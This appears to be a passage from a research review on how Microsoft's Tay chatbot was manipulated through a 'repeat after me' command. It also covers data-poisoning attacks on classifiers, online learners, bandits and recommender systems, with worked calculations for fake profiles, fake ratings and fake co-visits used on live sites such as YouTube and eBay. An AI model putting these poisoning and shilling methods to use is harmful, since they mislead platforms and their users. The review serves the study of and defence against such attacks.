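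More complex systems than word-counting filters were also vulnerable. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a standard type of classifier that separates two groups of examples with as wide a margin as possible. The classifier had to tell one handwritten digit from another, such as a 7 from a 1. The attacker gave an image the wrong label, then repeatedly made whichever small alteration would most increase the classifier's errors after retraining. Adding this one image to a training set of 100 raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20% in the runs they describe. This result is a worst case because the attacker knew all the training data, which they call a generally unrealistic assumption.

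Some of this knowledge existed inside Microsoft. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which classifies attacks on online learners, had a co-author at Microsoft Research. The company also backed a research centre that helped fund the SpamBayes study. Neither fact shows that anyone on Tay's team had read the work. In a company as large as Microsoft, a specialist in network security may never meet the people who build a chatbot.

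Tay's developers would still have had to adapt the research. Researchers can measure an attack on a spam filter as a rise in errors because each email has a right answer. A chatbot's reply to "hi" has no single right answer. The studies also concern attacks on learning, so they gave Microsoft a reason to be careful about letting Tay train on strangers' messages, but reading them would not have led anyone to notice the risk of a command that repeated text without learning from it.

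### What Microsoft said it tested

In his apology, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Peter Lee listed "a lot of filtering", "extensive user studies with diverse user groups" and stress tests "under a variety of conditions". The stress tests were meant "to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Microsoft has not published the test plans, so outsiders can only infer from these phrases and Tay's behavior how the testing overlooked a hostile crowd.

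Lee's claim about filtering conflicts with press coverage from the time, in which Ingram wrote that Microsoft had apparently not applied any automated filter to specific terms, including racist labels. He cites the artificial intelligence expert Azeem Azhar, who said that a blacklist of terms or a narrower range of replies would not have been hard to build. Lee and Ingram may each be partly right. Tay deflected some provocations in ordinary conversation but not through the repeating game, so a tester who tried only ordinary conversation could have reported in good faith that the filter worked. Applying a blacklist to everything Tay posted would have taken little work and closed much of that gap, although it would have missed vile claims made entirely in ordinary words.

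User studies could miss the problem even with a large and varied group of participants. Lee does not say how the groups were diverse. Even if Microsoft chose people of different ages, backgrounds and regions, it may have had nobody who wanted to embarrass the company. People who agree to join a company's study usually cooperate with it, and in a private trial they have no audience to impress.

The numbers were also against the studies. Suppose that each person who tries Tay has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering a particular exploit. The chance that at least one of n people finds it is

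1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If 1 in 10,000 users would discover a particular weakness, the chance that at least one person in a 200-participant study finds it is about 2%. MIT Technology Review reported that Tay quickly gained over 50,000 Twitter followers, and for 50,000 people the chance is more than 99%. The 1 in 10,000 rate is invented, but the chance of any rare discovery rises with the number of users in the same way. Study participants would also normally keep their discoveries to themselves, whereas on 23 March one person's discovery reached everyone reading the forum.

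A participant may have found the repeating game and enjoyed it. Researchers looking for "a positive experience" would then have counted the function as a success. Hostile users also had a positive experience, in that Tay gave them what they wanted. The harm was to other people, including Zoe Quinn, whom Tay insulted at somebody else's request. Researchers cannot detect that kind of harm if they only ask the person in the conversation whether it went well.

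"Stress-tested" is the vaguest item on Lee's list. Engineers often use the term for tests with heavy traffic or strange input, and Tay may well have passed both. Whatever the test conditions were, one team can hardly have reproduced a crowd of users who shared their results for hours. If Tay did learn from conversations during the day, the tests were also limited because they examined a version that had not yet had those conversations.

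### Why XiaoIce was weak evidence

Microsoft had also already run XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot that Lee said some 40 million people were using. He wrote that its success led the company to wonder whether such a bot would be as captivating in a "radically different cultural environment". That is a question about popularity, and he did not claim that XiaoIce proved Tay safe. But two years with so many users could easily have reassured the people who approved the launch.

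The strength of a record like that depends on how many serious attacks it includes. If ten people tried hard to corrupt a bot and all failed, the true chance of an attack succeeding could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, since 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.05. Another 40 million friendly users would not lower that figure. Microsoft has not said how many people attacked XiaoIce, or how.

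Attacks on XiaoIce may have been rarer than attacks on Tay. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* cites a New York Times report that people turned to XiaoIce after a heartbreak or the loss of a job, and often told it "I love you". A prankster gains little from corrupting a bot in a private conversation like that. On Twitter, Tay's replies were public and carried the name of a famous company, so every success was worth showing off. Chinese platforms also censored far more speech than Twitter did. And XiaoIce's filters had presumably been tuned to Chinese, so they would have done little to catch English slurs or American political slogans.

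### The argument that developers should expect this

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) make the strongest case against Microsoft in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They argue that somebody on the team behind an ordinary program understands the code well enough to connect an error with its cause. Developers cannot be confident about the behavior of what the paper calls learning software, which changes its program in response to its interactions. They conclude that learning software "always has this sort of vulnerability" and that a developer should expect it. Tay's team may not have anticipated this particular risk, but it should have expected Tay to do something unanticipated and reduced that risk before the launch.

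The authors conclude that developers should control the environment in which the system first learns, be open and humble about what they don't know, and test and filter more than they would for ordinary software. Lawmakers should also protect the public with something like the review boards that approve university research on human subjects. The authors think such a board would probably have objected to Tay, since its replies were unpredictable and the people those replies might affect had not volunteered.

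They also argue that staff should have monitored Tay closely during its first 24 hours. If staff had held back offensive replies, the public would have seen none of them, and the attackers would not have known whether they were succeeding. Tay sent about 100 tweets a minute, so if each took ten seconds to check, the work would have needed about 17 reviewers at a time. Microsoft could have paid for that many reviewers or slowed Tay down.

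Tay's worst tweets came from a function that repeated text on command, which is ordinary fixed code. Someone at Microsoft wrote or installed it, and anyone who read it could have said what it would do, so conventional testing could have found the fault. Miller and colleagues, by contrast, assume that hostile users taught Tay its abuse, and they trace the failure to the nature of learning software. Microsoft has less of an excuse for these tweets than they allow.

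Their advice is also very general. "Expect surprises" applies to every system that learns from its users, including the many that never cause a scandal, and it does not help a tester decide what to try. They went further in a 2011 paper, which they quote, saying that they preferred artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". That standard would rule out most online learning, along with its benefits. It is easier to defend the 2017 paper's more moderate demand that a developer who cannot predict a system's behaviour should limit how many people it can reach until there is evidence that it behaves well.

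### Hindsight and what Microsoft could have foreseen

Nearly everyone who called Tay's failure obvious did so after it had happened, so their judgments may reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was once one knows the outcome. Sinders (2016), who designs and tests chatbot software, argued in *Microsoft’s Tay is an Example of Bad Design* that a bot people can teach to be racist has a design flaw. Her experience gives this view some weight, but she wrote on 24 March, after Tay had failed. Ftrain's *Meet Tay* collects several similar reactions. Derek Mead of Motherboard wrote that nearly every major corporate campaign online ends in trolling and gave Coca-Cola as his example. That is surely an exaggeration, since campaigns that pass without incident don't make the news. Ben Brown, who ran a chatbot company, asked why Tay lacked a filter on subjects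 such as Hitler, but guessed that its makers had never imagined people would train it to say such things.

A fairer test counts only what people had published before 23 March 2016. Garvan's essay appeared a day too late to count. The Coca-Cola reports qualify, as do the studies of poisoning and the general warnings of Miller and colleagues, who wrote in 2008 that not knowing how an artificial agent will eventually behave does not release its designers, or those who deploy it, from responsibility. None of these sources predicted that Tay would fail or gave the odds that a given public bot would be attacked. But even low odds would have justified checking which functions republish users' words, because the effort would have been very small compared with the damage to Microsoft and to the people Tay insulted.

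Lee replied that no company can fully predict how people will misuse such a system without learning from mistakes. He also said that his team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this specific attack. The general point is true, and research supports it. Barreno and colleagues had warned that evaluating a learner against one type of attack would start an arms race, because attackers would switch to types the evaluation had left out. But Lee also conceded that Microsoft had foreseen abuse in general, so the remaining dispute is about how hard the company should have searched for specific attacks.

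Testers need to search for exploits as an attacker would, but they don't need to guess which one the public will find first. Huang and colleagues describe the security of a learner as a game in which the defender chooses a learning method and the attacker then chooses an attack, possibly knowing the defender's choice. A study with friendly users leaves out the attacker's move. If only one in 10,000 of those users' messages produces an abusive tweet, the developers may reasonably feel comfortable, but an attacker who has found such a message can send it every time.

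An engineer who checked whether each of Tay's functions let strangers dictate what Tay published would have found that "repeat after me" plainly did. But no list of functions would have revealed Tay's statement about Ricky Gervais and Hitler in advance. At most, Microsoft could have estimated how often Tay produced remarks of that kind and let fewer people see them at first.

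## How far can a few hostile users move a learner, in theory?

How far a few hostile users can move a learner depends first on how much weight it gives to new input compared with old. Suppose a learner averages all its inputs equally. It has received 10,000 honest inputs of value 0, and an attacker wants to move the average to 1. After M hostile inputs of value 1, the average is M/(10,000 + M), so the attacker needs 10,000 inputs to move it halfway.

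Now suppose the learner keeps a running average instead, in which every new input has the same fixed weight α:

mₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)mₜ + αzₜ

Here mₜ is the average at time t and zₜ is the new input. If α is 0.05, each hostile input keeps 95% of the weight on the previous average. Since 0.95 to the 14th power is about 0.49, fourteen hostile inputs in a row move the average more than halfway to their value. This is true regardless of how many honest inputs came before, even if there were ten million.

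Developers accept this weakness so that the system can keep up with a changing world. If honest opinion shifted from 0 to 1, the plain average would need 10,000 new inputs to get halfway, and the running average would need 14. The numbers are the same as for the attack because both formulas treat sincere and hostile input alike. A smaller α slows the running average's response to attacks and to honest change equally. It also makes the average steadier when honest inputs vary, since a running average fluctuates about as much as a plain average of (2 − α)/α inputs.

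| Learner | Hostile inputs in a row to move it halfway | Honest inputs to undo half of that shift | As steady as a plain average of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 10,000 inputs | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 inputs |
| Running average, α = 0.001 | 693 | 693 | 1,999 inputs |
| Running average, α = 0.01 | 69 | 69 | 199 inputs |
| Running average, α = 0.05 | 14 | 14 | 39 inputs |

A learner that adapts slowly takes longer to corrupt but also longer to recover. The fourteen inputs also have to arrive together. If hostile inputs make up 5% of the stream and are scattered among honest ones, the running average stays around 0.05 and never gets near halfway. Fast adaptation mainly helps attackers who can concentrate their input in a burst, such as a crowd that arrives from a forum on the same afternoon.

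The trade-off persists in much more complicated learners. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study models that train on one task after another. Each update fits the new task but pays a penalty for moving away from the previous parameters. With a single parameter w, a squared loss and a penalty of strength h, the update minimises

½(w − z)² + ½h(w − wₜ₋₁)²

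The solution is a running average with α = 1/(1 + h), so a penalty of 19 gives the α = 0.05 used above. Hu and Duan prove that if an attacker poisons a constant share of the tasks and shifts the data in them, there are problems for which no penalty can guarantee that the model converges on the right answer. Such poisoning looks statistically like a legitimate change of task, and a penalty strong enough to keep it out also hinders the learning needed for convergence. They can guarantee convergence if the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, however long training goes on, or adds limited noise without shifting the data's average.

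The theorem covers only learners that rely on a penalty of this kind, and some learners also store old examples to compare with new ones. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that every attack succeeds. But the theorem rules out a guarantee when a constant share of tasks is poisoned, and this case is realistic because a persistent group of hostile users would produce it.

### Poisoning as a control problem

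So far the attacker has sent the same value every time. An attacker who can watch the learner and adapt has better options. Engineers would call this attacker's task a control problem, like that of a pilot who weighs an aircraft's distance from its intended course against the effort of each correction.

Zhang and colleagues write the attacker's problem in this form. At each step the attacker replaces the honest item zₜ with aₜ and pays a cost:

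cost = λ × (distance of the learner from the attacker's goal) + (size of the change from zₜ to aₜ)

The weight λ expresses how much the attacker cares about the goal compared with the effort. The attacker tries to minimise the sum of effort and λ-weighted distance from the goal over time, with each later step counting slightly less. How distance is defined depends on the goal, which may be to bring the learner close to a particular model, move it far from a good one, or make it wrong about a single chosen input.

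The running average shows why an attacker benefits from planning ahead. Altering an input by one unit moves the average by α immediately, and the effect then fades over many steps. Summed over all steps, the effect is 1. With an α of 0.05, an attacker who considers only the immediate effect counts a twentieth of the total and will usually conclude that a large alteration is not worth the effort.

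Zhang and colleagues tested this on a program that sorts numbers into two clusters and keeps a centre for each. The centres began at −2 and +2. Honest data, which lay around −1 and +1, would pull them inward, but the attacker wanted to move them outward to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, an attacker who did nothing incurred a total penalty of 3,643 for missing the goal. An attacker who minimised the penalty at each step separately still incurred 3,372. One who planned 100 steps ahead incurred 1,265, almost as little as the 1,256 of a hypothetical attacker who knew all the future data. The planner altered the early data heavily to drive the centres to the goal, then needed only small alterations to keep them there. On ten streams drawn from real datasets, the step-by-step attacker again did little better than no attack. The planner matched the all-knowing attacker on the seven streams where it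 had enough computing time to look 80 steps ahead.

A real attacker has to estimate what honest users will send. Zhang and colleagues prove that a wrong estimate adds at most γCε/(1 − γ)² to the attacker's total cost, where γ is the discount per step, C the largest possible cost of one step and ε the error in the estimate. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, this bound is 9,900Cε, but the total cost can never exceed 100C. The theorem is therefore informative only when ε, which can be as large as 2, is below about 0.01. The experiments are much better evidence that an attacker can manage without exact knowledge of the data.

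Margiotta and colleagues simplify the problem until most of it has an exact solution. A "teacher" model supplies correct labels for a stream of examples, and a "student" learns from them online. The attacker leaves the examples alone but shifts every label a fraction a of the way towards the label they would prefer. If the student is a linear model that learns from very large batches, it settles the same fraction a of the way from the teacher to the attacker's target. Up to a common factor, the attacker's cost is then ½(1 − a)² for the remaining distance plus ½Ca² for the effort, where C is the price of altering labels. The total is smallest at

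a = 1/(1 + C)

The student's parameters therefore move smoothly as the attack penalty C falls, but its accuracy drops abruptly. If the attacker wants every answer reversed, the student keeps answering correctly until it has moved halfway to the target, at C = 1, and gets everything wrong beyond that point. The drop is less abrupt with small batches. Margiotta and colleagues found the same kind of collapse in image classifiers, including large pre-trained networks in which only the last layer kept learning. A developer who monitors only accuracy could thus notice little wrong until the student is close to the threshold.

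These results assume that the attacker alters every label. The closest case to a few hostile users is an attacker who reaches only a share ρ of each batch. For large batches, the student then settles at 1/(1 + C/ρ) of the way to the target, as if C had been divided by ρ. At C = 1, it moves 50% of the way if the attacker controls every label, 9% if they control a tenth and 1% if they control a hundredth. This calculation assumes that the attacker ignores the honest labels, and one who accounted for them could make larger alterations. However, in this linear case the shift is always ρ times the alteration. If no label can go beyond the attacker's target, a hostile share of 1% moves the student at most 1% of the way there, the same limit as for the running average with a steady hostile share.

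Small batches help the attacker in this model. At C = 1, the student moves 75% of the way when it learns from one example at a time, 55% with batches of ten and 50% with very large batches. Larger batches weaken the attack because the attacker must apply the same alteration to the whole batch instead of tailoring it to each example. An attacker who can tailor each alteration moves the student 75% of the way at any batch size. Hostile users of a real product each write their own input, so larger batches alone are unlikely to give much protection.

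Margiotta and colleagues found that an attacker who looks one update ahead can do nearly as well as an all-knowing one, whereas Zhang and colleagues' step-by-step attacker failed. The two attackers count benefits differently. Margiotta and colleagues multiply the benefit at the next step by a weight that reflects how long an input's effect lasts, about 50 in their linear experiments. An attacker apparently needs no elaborate plan if they give lasting effects the right weight, which they may be able to find by trial and error.

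### Early and late attacks

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) assumes an attacker who knows the whole stream, including its future, but can alter at most K items and must keep each one within the normal range of values. Without the range limit, a single input of 20 could move a running average with an α of 0.05 from 0 to 1 in one step. Any system that accepts only ratings from 0 to 1 rules this out.

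The learner was a linear classifier that learned by gradient descent from a stream of 400 items. Wang and Chaudhuri compared step sizes that stayed constant, shrank slowly (in proportion to 1/√t) or shrank fast (in proportion to 1/t). An attacker who cared only about the final classifier did best by altering the last items when steps were constant or shrank slowly, and the earliest items when steps shrank fast. An attacker who wanted errors throughout the stream mostly did best by starting early. On all but the simplest dataset, attackers who exploited the order of the items did more damage than those who ignored it.

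Learners with fast-shrinking steps were the most vulnerable. This seems to conflict with the opening example, because a plain average is also a learner whose steps shrink in proportion to 1/t. The difference is in the exact size of the steps. Steps of exactly 1/t give all inputs equal final weight, but with steps of 0.25/t, the first of 400 inputs ends up with nearly 100 times the weight of the last. Late attackers can barely move such a learner, but its earliest users can move it a long way. Wang and Chaudhuri also conjecture that the vulnerability arises because the classifier depends critically on a few initial points. They recommend methods in which no version depends heavily on a few inputs, for instance by averaging many recent versions, but they did not test that idea under attack.

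A developer therefore can't make a learner safe simply by slowing its learning after launch. This helps if the early input was honest, but if hostile users arrive on the first day, slower learning preserves what they taught it.

### Bandits and the price of steering them

The learners above receive input whatever they do, whereas a bandit repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward for that option. A common example is a news site that chooses which headline to show and records whether the reader clicks. The site learns nothing about the headlines it didn't show, so it has to keep trying headlines that look worse in case it has misjudged them.

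Researchers measure a bandit by its regret, the reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. If μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ(iₜ) that of the option picked in round t, the regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Σₜ (μ* − μ(iₜ))

Suppose readers click on one headline 5% of the time and on another 4% of the time. Showing the worse one 1,000 times loses an expected ten clicks, and this loss is called regret. When nobody interferes, a good algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of T, the number of headlines shown, because it picks worse options less and less often.

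In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018), Jun, Ma and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this efficiency. Their attacker sees which option the learner picked and what reward it earned, and can lower that reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to pick a particular inferior option, the target, almost always. The attacker never changes the target's rewards. Whenever the learner picks another option, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that option's average safely below the target's.

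The learner then behaves as if the target were the best option and tries the rivals only about log T times in T rounds. The attacker changes rewards only in those rounds, so the total change also grows with log T. Going from 10,000 rounds to ten million raises log T by only 75%. Raising the target's rewards instead would take a far larger total change, because the attacker would have to intervene in nearly every round.

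Jun and colleagues proved the result for two popular algorithms, ε-greedy and UCB. ε-greedy usually picks the option with the best average reward so far and occasionally picks at random. UCB picks the option with the highest sum of its average reward and a bonus that shrinks as the option is tried more often. In simulations with two options, ε-greedy picked the inferior one 6 times in 10,000 rounds without an attack and 9,994 times under attack. UCB picked it 156 times in ten million rounds without an attack, and in all but two rounds under attack. Both algorithms worked as designed, efficiently finding the best option according to the rewards they received.

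Later work reduced the total change to rewards that an attack requires and extended the attack to more algorithms. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) shows how to steer UCB with a total change on the order of √(log T) and proves the first lower bound on the change an attacker needs. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) covers bandit algorithms that don't assume rewards follow a stable pattern. It proves that an attacker can steer any of them whose average regret per round falls to zero, with a total change that becomes negligible relative to T. Low regret doesn't protect these algorithms because they achieve it on the altered rewards.

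Control over the reward in every round is an extraordinary power, and hardly any user has it. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, take it away. Their attacker cannot touch genuine feedback and can only add a limited number of fake records, with rewards inside the permitted range, as somebody with fake accounts could. The attacker waits until a rival option has N records and then adds enough records with the lowest permitted reward to pull its average down to a level ℓ, safely below the target's own average. If the rival's average is μ̂ and the lowest reward is r, this takes

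n = N(μ̂ − ℓ)/(ℓ − r)

fake records. UCB then leaves the rival alone for a time that grows exponentially with N.

For example, suppose a restaurant app makes a million recommendations among ten restaurants. With one setting of the attack, N has to be about 1,382. If the nine rivals average 4.5 stars and ℓ is 3 stars, the attacker needs about 1,037 one-star ratings for each rival, or about 9,300 in all. These fake ratings equal under 1% of the recommendations, but at the time of the attack they make up 43% of each rival's ratings. The app then stops recommending the rivals, so hardly any new honest ratings arrive to correct their averages. This is the main way in which a bandit is more fragile than a plain average, which honest users would eventually correct.

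Zeng and colleagues prove that, for UCB and several other algorithms, the number of fake records needed becomes negligible relative to T, even if the attacker can inject only small batches at intervals. This removes the most unrealistic assumption of the earlier work and leaves its conclusion largely intact. The example depends on the app being the only source of ratings, since diners who find a rival by walking past it and then rate it would undo some of the damage.

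### Bandits that tolerate corruption

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) studies how well a bandit can do if an attacker corrupts some of its rewards. It measures the total corruption, C, by adding up the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward in each round. If a click is worth 1 and a non-click 0, an attacker who turns 100 clicks into non-clicks causes a corruption of 100.

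Standard algorithms can fail even when C is small. One of them tries all options in turn and permanently drops any that seems clearly worse than another. An attacker who corrupts roughly the first log T rounds can get the best option dropped, and the algorithm's regret then grows in proportion to T.

Lykouris and colleagues' remedy is to run several copies of the algorithm at different speeds. A slow copy decides only a small, random fraction of the rounds, so on average it receives only that fraction of the corruption. It learns more slowly but more reliably, and its conclusions can overrule those of the faster copies. The regret grows in proportion to C, and the algorithm doesn't need to know C in advance. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with logarithmic regret on honest data must, under some attacks, lose an amount on the order of the corruption.

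Gupta, Koren and Talwar improved the bound considerably in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019). Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in periods of increasing length. In each period it tries every option, the promising ones more often. It relies only on estimates from the previous period, so old corruption loses its influence. It also never drops an option for good, so an option that looked bad because of early corruption can recover.

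With K options, corruption C adds a term on the order of KC to BARBAR's regret. In the earlier algorithm, this term is divided by the gap between the best option and each of the others, and the results are summed. With ten options, gaps of 0.1 and a corruption of 100, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the added regret falls from 90,000 to 1,000. But the constants are large. As Gupta and colleagues state the algorithm, it would choose at random for about the first 123,000 rounds of a million-round run with ten options and 99% confidence. A company is unlikely to accept that, so a practical version would need smaller constants than those in the proof. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends this work to ranked lists, in which a user reads from the top and clicks on the first attractive item.

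Jun and colleagues can steer a bandit with very little alteration of its rewards, while Gupta and colleagues can limit the damage, because the two papers give the attacker different powers and count alterations differently. Jun and colleagues' attacker sees the learner's choice before altering the reward, and only the alterations that the learner receives are counted. In the robust-bandit papers, the attacker has to fix the alterations before the learner makes its random choice, and they count towards C whether or not the learner picks the option concerned. Lowering the rewards of the rival options in every round would therefore make C proportional to T, and the guarantee would then be useless. By Jun and colleagues' reasoning, an attacker who saw every choice and knew the average rewards could steer BARBAR too, since it also concentrates on whatever option appears best.

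Hostile users of a real product fall between these two attackers. They see what the system shows them before they react, but they can falsify only their own reactions. Suppose they account for a steady 1% of the views of each of the two headlines above, never click on the better one and always click on the worse one. The better headline's measured click rate falls from 5% to 4.95%, and the worse one's rises from 4% to 4.96%, which is just enough to reverse their order. More generally, if the learner keeps testing both options, a hostile share s can reverse their order only if the true gap between them is smaller than s/(1 − s). Because honest readers rarely click, the hostile 1% of views produces about a fifth of the worse headline's clicks.

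Even in that example the site loses only one click per 100 views. Regret measures the learner's loss, which can be trivial even when whoever wrote the promoted headline gains a lot. The guarantees for robust bandits limit that loss but do little to limit the writer's gain. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* lists as an open problem how to defend against an attacker who promotes a chosen option and doesn't care about the learner's regret.

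### Which assumptions fail in real products

The results depend less heavily than one might think on the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge of the learner. Critics attack this assumption most readily, and it does exaggerate what outsiders can do. But Zeng and colleagues' attacker needs to know each option's average and number of ratings, which many review sites display. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) goes further and presents an attack for someone who can reach the data of only one task in the sequence and has no access to the trained model. Hu and Duan can guarantee eventual recovery from an attack confined to one task, but users have to live with whatever the model does in the meantime.

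Assuming that the attacker controls every input exaggerates the threat far more. Margiotta and colleagues' formula for partial control shows how quickly an attack weakens when most of the input is honest. But the assumption also leaves out one of a real attacker's advantages. An attacker who intercepts feedback can alter only what comes through, while one with fake accounts can choose which items to rate and when, and so can concentrate where honest input is scarce.

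Assuming a fixed environment mostly makes learners look safer than they are. Gupta and colleagues' guarantee, for example, assumes that honest rewards keep the same averages throughout. If tastes never changed, a developer could choose a very small α and treat any sudden movement as suspicious. Real tastes do change, so the developer has to let the learner follow them, which makes attacks faster and harder to detect. Change can also hurt attackers, because their estimates of honest behaviour go out of date and new honest input erases the effects of theirs. If the learner adapts quickly, I expect change to help attackers more than it hurts them, at least in attacks that need to last only a day.

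Most of these models also leave out the people who run the system. Wang and Chaudhuri's learner forces each input into the normal range, but Margiotta and colleagues model no defence, and Zeng and colleagues' learner accepts every fake record as genuine. A company that noticed a thousand one-star ratings for the same restaurant in an afternoon would presumably remove them. The theory therefore gives a fair idea of what an undetected attacker could do with a given share of the input, but not of how large a share an attacker could obtain before somebody noticed.

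## How have coordinated users steered recommenders and rankings?

Recommenders choose which films, songs, products or videos to show each person. They learn from ordinary use, so anyone who can open an account can supply some of their training data. Controlled studies since the early 2000s have shown that a few fake accounts can get an attacker's chosen item widely recommended. In 2017, researchers did something similar on YouTube, eBay and other live sites. There is much less evidence about what real attackers have achieved, partly because their activity can look the same as enthusiastic fans' activity.

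### How a fake profile works

A film site can arrange its ratings in a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. Most cells are empty, because nobody has seen more than a small part of the catalogue. The recommender estimates the missing ratings and suggests the films with the highest estimates. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, studied a common method that fills each gap by consulting people with similar tastes. It predicts user u's rating of film i as

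p(u,i) = r̄(u) + Σ w(u,v)·[r(v,i) − r̄(v)] / Σ w(u,v)

Here r̄(u) is u's average rating, and w(u,v) measures how closely the ratings of u and v agree. The sums run over the users v who have rated the film and agree most with u. The method starts with u's average, then raises or lowers it by how far similar users rated this film above or below their own averages.

Suppose Ana has given four popular films 5, 4, 2 and 1 stars, an average of 3. Ben has given those films the same ratings and an obscure fifth film 2 stars. His average is 2.8, which puts the obscure film 0.8 below it, so the site predicts 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 stars for Ana.

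The producer of the obscure film now creates a fake profile. The profile gives the four popular films their average ratings, which the site displays and which happen to match Ana's, and gives the obscure film 5 stars. The profile's average is 3.4, so its rating of the obscure film is 1.6 above average. Its tastes look as close to Ana's as Ben's do, so the prediction for Ana rises to 3 + (−0.8 + 1.6)/2 = 3.4 stars. Three such profiles would raise it to 4.

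Rating popular films makes each fake profile resemble many real people. The obscure film is an easy target because it has only one honest rating for the fake ones to outweigh. If twenty people like Ben had rated it and the site counted them all, the three fake profiles would have raised the prediction only from 2.2 to about 2.5.

### Experiments with fake ratings

Lam and Riedl tested such profiles on a copy of about a million ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group ran. The ratings came from 7,463 users and covered 3,404 films. The researchers chose 22 films to promote and added 25, 50 or 100 fake profiles that gave those films the top rating. They then counted how many of the 22 appeared in each user's first 40 recommendations, because half of all MovieLens searches ended within the first 40 films.

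Before the attack, users' top 40 lists contained an average of 0.57 target films. The average rose to about 7.9 with 25 fake profiles that imitated each film's average rating, and to about 11.5 with 100 profiles. An attack that needed less information still raised it to about 4.6, using 25 profiles whose other ratings were drawn at random based only on the average and spread of ratings across the whole site.

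The hundred fake profiles made up only 1.3% of the accounts, but each rated the entire catalogue, so they supplied about a quarter of all the ratings. As with the long emails that poisoned SpamBayes, counting the attackers understates their share of the input. Lam and Riedl acknowledge that an operator could easily spot such accounts. Their result shows that the method was weak, but an attacker trying to stay hidden would have needed smaller profiles and perhaps more of them.

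A second method, which compares films instead of people, resisted manipulation much better. It predicts Ana's rating of a film from her own ratings of similar films. With 100 of the better-informed fake profiles, the number of target films in the average top 40 rose only from 0.24 to about 0.5. A likely reason is that fake profiles can change which films the system treats as similar, but not Ana's own ratings. One attempt to push the target films down this method's rankings backfired. After 100 profiles with random tastes gave those films the lowest rating, their appearances in the top 40 rose by 333%.

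None of the attacks raised the recommender's average error by more than 0.023 stars. An operator who watched only overall accuracy might not have noticed the attacks, although Lam and Riedl point out that researchers sometimes treat improvements of that size as significant.

Many later recommenders use matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In the simplest case each list holds one number, u for the user and v for the film, and the prediction is uv. If everyone who has rated a film has u = 1, the best-fitting v is the average of its ratings. On a scale from −2 to 2, two honest ratings of −1 give the film a v of −1. Adding two fake ratings of 2 raises v to 0.5, which raises the prediction for everybody with similar tastes. With longer lists, the attacker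 also has to work out which tastes to imitate.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016), Li, Wang and colleagues used a program to choose fake ratings for an attacker who knew the recommender's method, settings and data. The program started with random ratings and improved them through repeated small changes, much as Biggio and colleagues altered their mislabelled image. The resulting profiles did better than random ones at promoting a chosen film and at making predictions less accurate overall. Li and colleagues express the size of an attack as a percentage of users, so each 1% would be 1,380 accounts on their main dataset of 138,000 users.

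Their attacker could also disguise its profiles. The most damaging profiles rated films picked at random, and a standard statistical test could distinguish these choices from those of real people. Li and colleagues then made the program favour profiles that resembled normal users, which did slightly less damage but showed no difference on the same test. Other checks might still detect them, because the test compared only which films the accounts had rated. Li and colleagues suggest that operators also look for unusual correlations between ratings.

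Fang, Yang and colleagues (2018) attacked recommenders that treat users and items as a network. They report that when fake accounts made up 1% of users, the system recommended a target item to 580 times more normal users in certain scenarios. This ratio depends heavily on how many users were recommended the item before the attack. If it was one in 10,000, a 580-fold increase would bring it to about 6%. By 2021 researchers had also designed attacks on recommenders based on deep learning.

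### Fake visits on live websites

A recommender can also learn from what people look at, without any ratings. Under the heading "People who viewed this also viewed", a shop lists items that many people have visited in the same session. Yang and Gong (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, cite publications by Google and Amazon according to which both companies have used such a method. YouTube's version calculated the similarity of videos i and j as

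s(i,j) = c(i,j) / [n(i)·n(j)]

where c(i,j) is the number of times people watched both videos in one session and n is a video's total number of views. Dividing by total views stops the most popular videos from appearing on every list, but it also makes obscure videos easy to promote. Suppose the last video on a list has 10,000 views, and 400 of these came from people who also watched the video that the list accompanies. A target video with 1,000 views and no such overlap needs only 42 fake co-visits to overtake it, since 42/1,042 is more than 400/10,000. YouTube left out videos with very few views, but fake visits also count towards that minimum.

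Yang and Gong tested the attack on the live sites. One computer opened pairs of pages in the same session, and a service costing about $10 a month made the visits appear to come from many countries. On YouTube they limited themselves to about 2,400 fake co-visits every twelve hours, or roughly 100,000 over three weeks. By the end, the 20 videos they were promoting each appeared, on average, on the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos. More than half of their attempts to get a video onto a particular list succeeded. The lists changed within one or two days, so the researchers could see which attempts had failed and try others.

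The attack worked to varying degrees elsewhere. eBay gave more weight to registered users, so the researchers created ten fake accounts there. The attack succeeded less often on eBay than on YouTube. Yang and Gong attribute this to eBay not showing view counts for items, which forced them to guess how many fake visits they needed. On LinkedIn, they used five real accounts and got each target person onto about 15 additional lists. On Yelp, they used several fake accounts and got each target restaurant onto the lists of more than 20 others.

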